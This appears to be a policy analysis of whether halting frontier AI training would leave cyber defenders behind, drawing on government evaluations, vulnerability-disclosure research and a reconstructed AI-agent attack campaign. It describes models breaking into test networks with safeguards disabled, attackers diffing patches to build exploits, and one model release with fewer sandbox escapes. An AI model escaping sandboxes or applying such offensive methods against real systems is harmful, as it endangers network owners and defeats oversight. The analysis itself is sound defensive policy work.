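The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models attack computer systems, partly by measuring the length of the tasks they can complete 80 percent of the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, as of February 2026, this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend. If the 4.7-month pace continued, a one-year halt would limit models to tasks about a sixth as long as those they could have completed without it. AISI cautions that the trend is not a forecast.

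AISI's hardest test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that, with their safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median time and cost as 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

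A new model can therefore make a task possible or just cheaper. Defenders could make up for a lost price cut by spending more, but that might not give them an ability their model lacks. Some new models also add much less than others. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, is better at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

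Developers can also improve a model without giving it a new name. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and only the later version completed both of AISI's earlier simulated networks. A halt would therefore need a rule on whether companies could keep training models they already had.

### Aisle's small models

A test by the security company Aisle seems to suggest that new models add very little. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested eight cheap models, most of them open-weight, on a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a major Mythos discovery. All eight recognised it, including the smallest, which cost 11 cents per million tokens (the units of text by which companies charge).

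But Aisle had shown the models the faulty function and told them that its data came from the network. In some tests it also hinted at the kind of mistake. Mythos had to work out where to look in a whole program. Fort accepts that the small models would do no better, and might do worse, if they had to search on their own. A critic on the LessWrong page for *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* cites an experiment by another company, Semgrep, in which even leading models missed the flaws when they had no hints.

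The small models did much worse on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD. Only one of the eight identified the whole problem, and another labeled the code robust. Aisle later tested six of the models on the repaired FreeBSD function three times each. Only one correctly classified it as safe every time, and three wrongly reported a flaw every time. A maintainer who relied on those three would waste a lot of time on false alarms.

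Fort founded Aisle, which sells a bug-hunting system that can use any company's models, so Aisle benefits if customers believe that the system matters more than the model. But Aisle's follow-up test was more realistic. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that sends every file in a program to a cheap model, then asks the model several times whether each finding is real. Aisle ran it on all 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel in ten hours.

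Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own checks, and Aisle reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and Aisle privately reported a memory flaw about 26 years old, whose severity was still undecided. Model use for the whole project, including other experiments, cost under $100. But the scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that Aisle had found with its full system, and it never detected some of them. Defenders could find many more flaws with cheap existing models, but finding the harder ones still requires better models or more sophisticated software around the models.

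### What can improve without training

During a halt, defenders could spend more computing time on each search. Opus 4.5 found and fixed a flaw in 11 percent of Shi and colleagues' tasks with a $5 limit, 19 percent with a $10 limit and 34 percent with no limit. With no limit, it did almost as well as Opus 4.6 did with $10, but Opus 4.6 reached 63 percent when it had no limit either.

Weaker models seem to stop benefiting from longer runs sooner. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model, scored 10.4 percent with $5 and 10.6 percent with $10. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens for each attack on its simulated networks and thinks more tokens would have helped, especially for the most recent models. So the stronger the models are when a halt begins, the more defenders could probably gain afterwards by running them for longer.

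Better software around the model can help about as much. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded twice as often in Anthropic's tool, Claude Code, as in OpenHands, an open-source alternative. OpenHands filled the model's limited working memory with whole files, while Claude Code searched for the relevant lines. One small model wrongly reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function on all three tries without Aisle's scanner, but on none of three tries when the scanner had it review its findings repeatedly.

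Running the same search again is less useful. When a model failed one of Shi and colleagues' tasks, it usually failed a second time because it made similar mistakes. Giving the model a summary of its first attempt and an explanation of what went wrong raised Opus 4.5's score from 34 to 41 percent and Sonnet 4.5's from 11 to 15 percent.

Defenders could also combine existing models with fuzzers more effectively. Fuzzers are slow on their own. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that fuzzers take a median of 324 days to expose a flaw in the open-source projects Google tests continuously. But in DARPA's competition, a system built mainly around fuzzing found almost as many planted flaws as the winner.

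However, some flaws are nearly impossible to find by fuzzing. Mythos found one that had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, despite tests with millions of random files. The flaw appears only when a video frame has 65,536 sections, and normal frames have a few. A fuzzer is very unlikely to create such a frame by chance, so a model has to find the flaw by analyzing the code.

Repeated searches of the same code seem to find fewer new flaws over time, though the rate of decline varies. Several AI tools had already checked curl before Mythos's first search, which found one minor flaw. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than the earlier tools. Yet Aisle found six of 18 curl flaws disclosed around June, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). If a model finds few flaws, there may be few left, or it may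 be unable to detect the rest.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a program contains 800 flaws. The current model can find 600 of them, and only the next model could find the other 200. New code adds ten more a month, eight that the current model can find and two that only the next one could. The developers can repair 50 flaws a month. Without a halt, they would get the next model immediately.

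| Months from the start | Flaws left with a halt | Flaws left without a halt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 320 | 320 | 0 |
| 20 | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| 32 | 264 | 0 | 264 |

For the first 14 months, the developers have more known flaws than they can repair, so a halt makes no difference to the total. They then run out of flaws that the current model can find, apart from the eight new ones each month. With the next model, they would keep repairing 50 a month until none were left in month 20. After that, the difference grows by two a month.

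If the developers could repair 100 flaws a month, a halt would start to matter after about six and a half months. It would matter immediately if the next model also made repairs faster. An increase from 50 to 60 repairs a month would leave 120 fewer flaws unrepaired after a year.

The danger can also differ when the totals are equal, because the flaws that only the next model could find might include the worst ones, which the developers would want to repair first. But if every company observed the halt, many of the 240 flaws left in month 20 would probably stay hidden from attackers too.

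Many open-source projects seem to be in the early stage of this example, with far more reported flaws than their maintainers can repair. Firefox may be closer to the later stage. *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that Firefox's developers now spend 27 percent of their engineering effort on fixing security flaws, up from about 10 percent a year earlier. A halt would probably hurt a well-staffed project like Firefox first, because its developers can fix the flaws a better model finds.

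## Whether finding more flaws makes software safer

A halt would prevent defenders from finding flaws that only a later model could detect. This matters only if fixing those flaws would have reduced attacks. Security researchers have argued since the 2000s about whether such fixes do, because attackers can learn about a flaw from its published patch. If attackers would never have found the flaw themselves, the patch creates a new danger for everyone who is slow to install it.

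Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, turned this argument into a formula in 2004. Suppose a researcher is the first person to find a flaw. If the researcher reports it, the software's maker publishes a fix, and attackers break into systems whose owners have not installed it. Call the cost of these public attacks Cpub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there may be no attacks at all. But there is some probability, p, that an attacker also finds the flaw and exploits it in secret, at a cost of Cpriv. Somebody eventually notices, the maker publishes a fix, and the public attacks follow anyway. Reporting the flaw therefore lowers the expected cost only if

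p × (Cpriv + Cpub) > Cpub

If the secret attacks do as much damage as the public ones, p has to be above one half. Rescorla thought the secret attacks would probably do less damage, because few attackers would know about the flaw, and in that case p has to be higher still.

The value of p depends on how many flaws there are. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws and people will only ever find 100 of them, at random. An attacker then has at most a 10 percent chance of finding any particular flaw. If the number of flaws is practically unlimited, that chance is close to zero, and each repair leaves attackers with almost as many flaws to choose from as before.

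### Whether flaws run out

If flaws were running out, people should report fewer of them in a given version of a program as it ages. Rescorla checked this for four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and FreeBSD 4.0, using a public database kept by NIST, the US standards agency. None showed a statistically significant fall in reports. Rescorla then grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, and only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

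On the reading of the data most favourable to bug hunters, flaws had a half-life of about two and a half years, though another passage of the paper says three and a half. Even then, Rescorla doubted that reporting them was worthwhile, because people would rather suffer an attack later than now. At the discount rates economists normally use, reporting a flaw would pay off only if discovery by an attacker cost at least 12 percent more than discovery by a researcher.

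Rescorla's database did not reliably record when each flaw had entered a program. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter avoided this problem by tracing flaws through OpenBSD's source code by hand. They studied 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 87 of which were already present in the first version they examined. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. They tried seven statistical models, and the only one that fitted acceptably estimated that people had found about 68 percent of the older flaws. Half of the older flaws that people reported had taken at least 2.6 years to find.

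OpenBSD's developers care unusually deeply about security, so the result may not apply to other software. The number of reports also depends on how hard people look for flaws, which nobody had recorded. But a longer study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, supports the finding. It followed OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020 and Firefox from 2011 to 2020. Both became less vulnerable with time, although recent developers did not necessarily write safer code than earlier ones.

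Yet Mythos still found hundreds of flaws in Firefox, and the 27-year-old flaw it found in OpenBSD had survived almost the whole period that these studies cover. The earlier declines could still have been real. People had probably been using up the flaws that they and their tools could find, while others remained out of reach. A better model can find some of those.

During a halt, defenders could therefore expect existing models to find fewer and fewer flaws in old code, but new code would keep introducing more. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, quote Lohn's expectation that AI will bring "a larger number of more complex products to defend", and programmers could still use existing models to write such products during a halt.

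### Whether attackers would find the same flaws

Rescorla inferred the chance of rediscovery from the supply of flaws, but other researchers have counted actual cases. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) examined 182 flaws for which Microsoft had credited a finder between 2002 and 2004. Ozment used the finders' reports and emails to check whether people credited with the same flaw had worked independently. In 14 cases, or 7.7 percent, at least two people had found the flaw separately before Microsoft released a patch.

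Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had rare access to a private group's collection of 207 exploits developed between 2002 and 2016. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, they estimated a 5.7 percent chance that somebody else would discover any given flaw within a year. Ablon's conference slides, Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, give the flaws an average life of 6.9 years. Ablon also points out in the slides that low rediscovery may mean flaws are plentiful, in which case disclosing one may give only modest protection.

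Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) got a higher figure in *Taking Stock*. They collected more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and found that 12.7 percent of them had been reported by at least two separate parties. The rate was 10.8 percent for the browser Chrome and 21.9 percent for the phone system Android, but only two of 57 flaws in the cryptography library OpenSSL had more than one finder. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

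The kinds of flaw involved probably explain part of the difference from RAND's figure. Many people search Chrome for flaws because Google pays for reports, whereas RAND's group was collecting flaws it hoped would stay secret. RAND could also count a rediscovery only if the flaw became public.

None of these studies directly measures the chance that an attacker will find a flaw. The figures from Microsoft, Chrome and Android may be too high, because most people who report flaws would never use them in an attack. They may also be too low, because attackers do not file reports and the counting stops once a flaw is public. Herr and colleagues mention one case that involves attackers. Before hackers leaked tools belonging to the National Security Agency, someone had already discovered and used one of the five serious flaws in the leak. That would be a rate of 20 percent, but Herr and colleagues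 warn against relying on such a small and unrepresentative sample.

AI has probably raised the rate at which researchers find the same flaws since 2017. Ozment suggested that this happens because researchers use similar tools, examine the same security-critical parts of a program and rush to look for any newly discovered type of mistake. Two people who give the same model the same code have even more in common. Calif and OpenAI reported the fault behind PHP2Shell on the same day. The repeated failures on CyberGym-E2E suggest that copies of one model also tend to miss the same flaws.

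If so, rediscovery should be common among flaws that a widely available model can find and rare among the rest. An average over all flaws, such as 12.7 percent, would then be a poor estimate of the rate for either group.

### What happens when both sides improve

A better model usually helps both attackers and defenders. According to Murphy and Stone's summary of a 2019 analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, when both sides invest more, attackers benefit if total investment is low and defenders benefit if it is high. Attackers can use any flaw that defenders have missed, but a program that does not change has a limited number of flaws.

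For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance of finding any one of them, independently of each other. Attackers can use only the flaws they find that defenders have not repaired.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if defenders repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
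| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |

If defenders repair every flaw they find, better models help attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and help defenders after that. If defenders repair only half of what they find, attackers keep gaining as models improve.

A halt would therefore affect programs differently. It might come after the turning point for Firefox and delay further improvement, but it might keep an open-source project with a long backlog from becoming less safe. The example exaggerates the danger if both sides use the same model, because defenders who search first would remove many of the flaws that attackers were about to find.

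Murphy and Stone doubt that this analysis applies to most companies, because it assumes that defenders will invest more as the threat grows. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. They also note that real software keeps changing and that repairs can introduce new flaws, so even a very thorough defender may never fix every flaw.

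### Faster search and more inventive search

Lohn and Jackson (2022) examine how better tools for finding flaws affect security in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, a study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They argue that finding the same flaws faster probably helps defenders, but that continuing to find flaws after other tools have stopped finding new ones may do more harm than good.

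Their model assumes that the rate of discovery follows a power law. In its simplest form,

flaws found in month t = c ÷ t^k

The coefficient c is the number of flaws found in the first month, and the exponent k determines how quickly discoveries decline. Earlier research found exponents of two to four for fuzzers, so Lohn and Jackson use three. The exponent was about 0.4 for a large group of people who search separately and pool their results.

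Suppose a fuzzer and a group of people each find 100 flaws in the first month. By the tenth month, the fuzzer is finding flaws at a rate of about one every ten months, while the people still find 40 that month. The fuzzer will never find more than about 120 flaws in total. The people will have found about 570 after ten months and more than 2,500 after 100 months.

If the exponent is above one, the total number of flaws found approaches a limit, so a faster tool lets developers find nearly all of them sooner, perhaps before they release the program. At an exponent of one or less, the total has no limit in the model, and a faster tool gives defenders more flaws to repair and attackers more to exploit. A real program cannot contain infinitely many flaws, but people could easily still be finding new ones when the program is retired.

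Lohn and Jackson wrote before language models could do this work well, so their exponents do not cover such models. Mythos's discovery in FFmpeg showed some of the inventiveness they worried about. But repeated searches with one model seem to find fewer new flaws over time. A single model may therefore behave somewhat like a fuzzer, which can find only a limited set of flaws, while a series of new models may behave more like a group of people who keep having new ideas.

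On that reading, a halt would stop the kind of progress that Lohn and Jackson consider risky and allow the kind they favour. Engineers could keep making existing models faster and cheaper to run, and defenders could work through the flaws those models can find. This is one of the better arguments for a halt, but it depends on how well the comparison with fuzzers holds. Better software around an existing model can also make its search more inventive, as Aisle's experiments suggest.

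Lohn and Jackson's warning also depends on patches being installed slowly. They estimate that if AI wrote both exploits and patches instantly, the number of computers exposed 100 days after a flaw's disclosure would be 30 percent higher than it was when they wrote, because owners would still take as long to install the patches.

### When a fix reduces harm

These arguments can be combined into one condition, a simplified version of Rescorla's formula. It is meant to show which factors matter and cannot predict the number of attacks.

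Suppose defenders have found a flaw that attackers do not know about. Let r be the chance that attackers would find it on their own and use it. Let q be the chance that they turn its patch into an exploit and use that, and let u be the share of systems still unpatched when they do. Assume an attack does the same harm to every system it reaches.

If defenders leave the flaw alone, attackers find it with probability r and can attack every system, because there is no patch. The expected share of systems harmed is r. If defenders publish a fix, attackers exploit it with probability q and can reach only the share u. The expected share harmed is q times u. Fixing the flaw helps when

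r > q × u

The overall rate from Herr and colleagues gives an r of 12.7 percent. Lohn and Jackson report that about half of flaws had an exploit within 50 days, so q is about 50 percent. They also report that after 100 days only about half of machines had patches for half of the flaws, so 50 percent is a rough value of u for software that users update slowly. With these values, publishing a fix does more harm than good, because an average of 250 out of 1,000 systems would suffer an attack, compared with 127 if defenders left the flaw alone.

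If a browser updates itself, so that only 10 percent of copies are still unpatched when attackers have their exploit, the expected number harmed after a fix falls to 50. That is well below 127, so publishing the fix is clearly right. If the owner of an online service can patch it before anyone sees the change, u is zero and any chance of rediscovery justifies the repair.

Whether finding more flaws makes slowly updated software safer depends heavily on the period considered. If the chance of rediscovery stayed at RAND's 5.7 percent a year, the cumulative chance would be about 44 percent over ten years. A fix that looks harmful over one year could therefore be worthwhile for software that people will use for a decade.

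The result also changes if zero-days and n-days do different amounts of harm. A zero-day may do more harm to each system, because the owner has no patch and may not know what to look for. If it does twice as much, the flaw left alone causes as much harm as 254 ordinary attacks, and the fix becomes very slightly better than doing nothing. But attackers often save a zero-day for a few valuable targets, while many groups rush to use a flaw once it is public. If a zero-day did only half as much harm overall, the flaw left alone would cause as much harm as about 64 ordinary attacks. The fix would still help browser users, but it would look much worse for users of the slowly updated software.

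Google found that attackers exploit very few of the flaws that become public. That alone doesn't prove the case for fixing flaws, because attackers who have no use for a flaw would ignore it whether they learned of it from a patch or found it themselves. Their lack of interest therefore lowers r as well as q.

AI also affects both sides of the condition. Attackers who can use a model to find flaws raise r. Those who can build an exploit within hours raise q, and also u, because few organisations will have installed the patch by then. AI could therefore make discovery more urgent and each published patch more dangerous.

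### What a halt would change

For flaws that existing models can find, r is probably already high, and a halt would not stop defenders from finding and fixing them. For flaws that those models cannot find, r depends mainly on whether the halt also binds attackers.

The invented program in the previous section had 200 flaws that only the next model could find. Suppose r for these flaws is 2 percent if a halt holds attackers back, and 40 percent if attackers get better models while defenders do not. The table uses the same values of q and u as before, and one unit of harm is one flaw that exposes every system.

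| | Harm if the 200 flaws stay undiscovered | Harm if defenders find and fix them, slow updates | Harm if defenders find and fix them, automatic updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers held back | 4 | 50 | 10 |
| Attackers keep improving | 80 | 50 | 10 |

If the halt also holds attackers back, leaving the flaws undiscovered does less harm than publishing 200 patches, even with automatic updates. If attackers keep improving, the halt hurts defenders whether updates are fast or slow, and hurts them more when updates are fast. The 2 and 40 percent figures are assumptions, but the table shows that the critics' case depends heavily on whether attackers would keep improving, which in turn depends on who obeys the halt.

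A halt that binds attackers would also limit q for the flaws defenders keep fixing, so more of those fixes would be worthwhile for slow users.

These benefits might last only as long as the halt. If developers then released a much better model to everyone at once, r would jump for all the flaws still hidden, and defenders would have to find and repair them while attackers searched for them too. Rescorla's point about discounting still applies, since an attack years later is better than one now. The delay would be worth more if owners used it to get faster at installing updates, because that lowers u for every flaw anyone finds afterwards.

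## Who falls behind if others keep training

Whether attackers' models would stop improving in a halt depends on who stops training. All developers might stop, or the leading ones might stop while some governments or companies continue. Or all the large developers might stop while smaller groups keep adapting open-weight models that anyone can already download. In all three cases, defenders who rely on the leading companies would lose those companies' next models, but attackers' losses would vary widely.

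### Everyone stops

If every developer stopped training, attackers and defenders would keep the models they had. Approved defenders would start with an advantage because they can use restricted models such as Mythos, while most attackers must rely on open-weight models or stolen accounts. Attackers could close part of that gap without any training by getting access to better models that already exist.

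*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon expects automated defences to struggle to keep pace. If everyone observed a halt, defenders could still gain ground by using the time to make those defences reliable while attackers' models did not improve.

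### The leaders stop and a follower carries on

If the leaders halted training and a follower continued, the leaders' defenders would have better models only for a while. How long depends on how fast models improve. The testing organisation METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. The UK AI Security Institute uses a similar measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

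Suppose the leaders stop on 1 January 2027, when the follower is six months behind, and the follower keeps improving at METR's rate. Six months is 1.67 doublings, so at first the follower's models can complete tasks about a third as long as the leaders' models can. After t months, the follower's time horizon divided by the leaders' is

2^((t − 6) ÷ 3.6)

The follower catches up with the leaders after six months, on 1 July 2027, and then passes them. By January 2028, its models can complete tasks about three times as long as the leaders' models can, and by January 2029, about 32 times as long.

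If a follower keeps up the leaders' earlier pace, when it overtakes them depends only on how far behind it was when they stopped. A follower three months behind would pass them in April 2027, and one a year behind would pass them in January 2028. The doubling time determines how far ahead the follower gets afterwards.

Attackers who use the follower's models would see their tools improve from the first day of the halt, without waiting until July. Those tools would have improved without a halt too, so these attackers would lose almost nothing. The critics are most clearly right in this situation, because defenders would still lose the next model.

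Who else gains depends on what the follower does with its models. A government that kept the models secret would help its own spies against every foreign defender, and could also use the models to protect its own networks. If the follower published its models, criminals everywhere could use them, but so could defenders in the countries that had halted. After July those defenders would have a better model than the leading companies in their own countries could offer. Some would probably hesitate to trust a rival country's model with their security, even if they ran it on their own machines.

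### How much the rate can tell

METR measured its rate largely on software tasks, not on attacks. For hacking tasks, the UK AI Security Institute found a doubling every 4.7 months as of February 2026. At that rate, the follower would be about 14 times ahead of the leaders after two years, instead of 32 times. An earlier estimate from METR (2026), which goes back to GPT-2, gives a doubling time of 196 days and would put the follower about seven times ahead. At either rate, the follower still passes the leaders in July 2027.

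The doubling time seems fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete METR's tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons of individual models were much less certain, but the calculation does not use them.

However, a model with 32 times the time horizon is not 32 times as dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI models than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

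Test performance may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates extended from METR's chart with the lengths of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time inside AI companies. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, where a computer can check the answer. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

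Exploits are also easy to check, so METR's rate probably fits building exploits better than the rest of an attack. Choosing a target and finding a way through an unfamiliar network take more judgement. But weakness at judgement would also affect defenders, who have to decide whether a report matters and whether a patch is safe to install.

### Whether the follower would slow down too

Supporters of a halt can object that trailing developers keep up partly by learning from the leading ones. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and uses them to train a weaker one. If the strong models stopped improving, the models trained on their answers might improve more slowly too.

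A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use in China (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). A former Alibaba engineer said it appeals to developers who are short of computing power because they can pay once for an American model's answer to a difficult question, then use that answer repeatedly in training.

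A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the United States wants China to restrain distillation and Chinese developers want credit for their own work.

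The official's claim, even if true, is about how followers got closer to the leaders, so it does not show how fast they would improve alone. The leaders' existing models would also still be running during a halt, and a follower could keep distilling them until it had learned most of what it could from them. It might therefore slow down mainly after it had caught up.

The table shows the effects of different slowdowns, again assuming the follower starts six months behind. Full speed means a doubling every 3.6 months, half speed every 7.2 months, and quarter speed every 14.4 months.

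| Follower's speed after the leaders stop | When it passes them | Its time horizon after two years, compared with theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed throughout | Month 6 | 32 times |
| Full speed until it catches up, then half speed | Month 6 | 5.7 times |
| Half speed throughout | Month 12 | 3.2 times |
| Quarter speed throughout | Month 24 | Equal |

A slower follower ends up with a much smaller lead, but slowing does less to keep defenders from falling behind at all, because even at quarter speed the follower catches up in two years. To prevent that, the countries that halted would need some other way to hold the follower back. The United States said on 16 November 2026 that it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips. But Reuters notes that distillation could weaken such restrictions, since it lets Chinese developers build on work that American companies have already paid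 for.

### Only small groups keep adapting open models

In the third case, no large developer trains, but anyone can still adapt the open-weight models already in circulation. Distillation matters here too, because it needs few resources. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, having a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. A halt aimed at large training runs would probably miss work this small.

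According to Reuters, distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities, but it can preserve selected skills in a smaller, cheaper system. Hacking could be one of those skills. If so, attackers would catch up with the defenders who had the best restricted models, at least until the attackers' models were nearly as good. After that, attackers could gain further only by improving the software around their models, and defenders could improve theirs too.

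Defenders without access to restricted models could download the adapted ones, so they might fall no further behind attackers than they already were. Approved defenders would lose some of the advantage they held when the halt began, but they would have longer to use it than in the second case, and attackers would have no obvious way to get far ahead of them.

### What attackers use now

Attackers can already do a lot of damage with models that are not the best available. PaperCut, which makes printer management software for schools, offices and libraries, issued emergency patches on 27 August 2026 for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting, according to SC Media. Four days later, another attacker began using AI agents to work on the same flaws. GreyNoise, a security company that watches attackers through a network of internet sensors, reconstructed the campaign.

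The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, downloaded PaperCut's advisory and the software from before and after the patch. Comparing the two versions helped the agents build an exploit, and they broke into their first real victim in just under four hours. Once the full campaign began on 1 September, they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the following afternoon they had broken into at least 440 PaperCut servers, belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

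Of the 440 servers, 204 were in education. GreyNoise thinks this probably reflects who buys PaperCut rather than an attempt to target schools. The attacker took control of the whole network at only 12 organisations, seven of them in education. At one American high school this took seven minutes. But the attacker did not follow up every break-in, so the low number is not proof that the other networks were secure.

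The agents ran on a DeepSeek model, with OpenAI's Codex as the software around it. DeepSeek is a Chinese company known for cheap open-weight models. GreyNoise does not specify in its summary which of them the attacker used. A halt would not have prevented the campaign, because the model already existed and did not have to find an unknown flaw. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* concludes that AI mainly saved human effort rather than providing a new technique. The attacker's tools could work on 200 targets at once and retry failures up to 100 times.

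British evidence is consistent with this. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, and nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in attacks by 24 November. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to other models. Attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

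This finding supports the view that most defenders need basic precautions more than a better model. But precautions help only those who take them, and many businesses don't. In the British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 40 percent of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, and only 19 percent had given any staff cybersecurity training in the past year.

Good security practice may also stop fewer attacks as attackers' models improve. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two OpenAI models broke into the UK AI Security Institute's best-defended test network. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC now wants organisations to put less of their equipment on the internet and to patch within hours. If a developer that is now behind matched those two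 models and published its own, criminals could try similar attacks on real networks.

### Which defenders would lose most

A halt would directly affect defenders who search their own software for flaws, or have others search it, because fewer flaws would be found. These defenders include large software firms, many open-source projects, some equipment makers and some governments. Most hospitals, schools and small utilities have never searched for unknown flaws. They rely on their suppliers for patches and would lose any that those suppliers could no longer produce.

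The ranking below covers the second case, in which a follower keeps training. It is a judgement of how much worse off each group would be than if everyone had kept training. A group that suffers many attacks can still rank low if it would have suffered most of them anyway.

| Rank | Defenders | Whether they find their own flaws | What they would mainly lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Volunteer maintainers | Partly, often through outsiders' reports | Help with checking reports and writing fixes |
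| 2 | Makers and users of old or embedded equipment | Some makers do; users rarely do | Discovery of flaws in compiled software |
| 3 | Hospitals, schools and small utilities | No | Patches from their suppliers |
| 4 | States outside access programmes | Some do | Later models that they could have used after a general release |
| 5 | Large software firms | Yes | The largest number of discoveries |

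Volunteer maintainers come first because later models would probably help most with the work they have least time for. Attackers can read their source code, and the maintainers cannot hire staff to make up for a weaker tool. A halt might be a relief to them in the short run if it meant fewer reports of flaws to handle. But the follower's model would keep finding flaws in the same public code, and the people running it might not report them.

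Embedded equipment, such as a pump controller or a hospital scanner, has its software built in and often stays in use for many years. Its makers would go without models that were better at reading machine code, while attackers could get that ability from the follower. A flaw missed before sale could then stay open for most of the equipment's life. Users of equipment that no longer receives patches would lose less, because finding another flaw would not produce a fix. Their best protection is to disconnect or replace it, which depends more on money than on AI. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) says "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations with old weaknesses that AI can now uncover, and predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

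Hospitals, schools and small utilities run both open-source software and old equipment, so they would share the losses of the first two groups. They rank below those groups because they install many patches too late to benefit fully. Murphy and Stone call such defenders "trailing-edge organizations". Many spend little on security because they assume attackers will not bother with them, which was reasonable while skilled attackers were scarce.

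Cheap AI agents have already weakened the protection small organisations had from not being worth an attacker's time. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes another automated campaign and points out that an attacker no longer has to ask whether a Texas community college is worth an afternoon's work. A halt cannot restore that protection, because the agents run on existing models, but it could affect how far these organisations have to improve. Murphy and Stone argue that matching today's best defenders will not be enough, because attackers will keep getting faster. The standard defenders need to reach would rise more slowly if every developer stopped training, but if a trailing developer carried on, it would keep rising while defenders' tools stopped improving.

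States outside access programmes already lack the strongest restricted models, so a halt would only take away models they expected to receive later. They still get patches for products that large firms sell worldwide. Their main risk is in software that only one country uses, such as a national tax system, because foreign defenders have little reason to search it for flaws. These states usually have more specialists than a school or a small utility, and some could use the follower's models if the follower published them. A state targeted by the follower's spies would be much worse off, and could be among those that fall furthest behind.

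Large software firms would lose the most discoveries and notice the loss soonest, but they rank low because they have the source code, the staff and the best existing models. That rank could understate the risk to everyone who depends on them. Murphy and Stone note that state hackers often attack these companies, and that a successful attack can affect millions or billions of users. If a follower's secret model found a way into a major cloud provider, the provider's customers would suffer too, even if they had installed their own patches promptly.

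## Giving defenders first access to existing models

A training halt would leave existing models running, so governments and AI companies could make up part of defenders' loss by giving them the strongest of those models first. Defender-first access means letting vetted defenders use a capable model before, or instead of, the public. AI companies already run several such programmes, though they designed them to manage new releases, not to accompany a halt.

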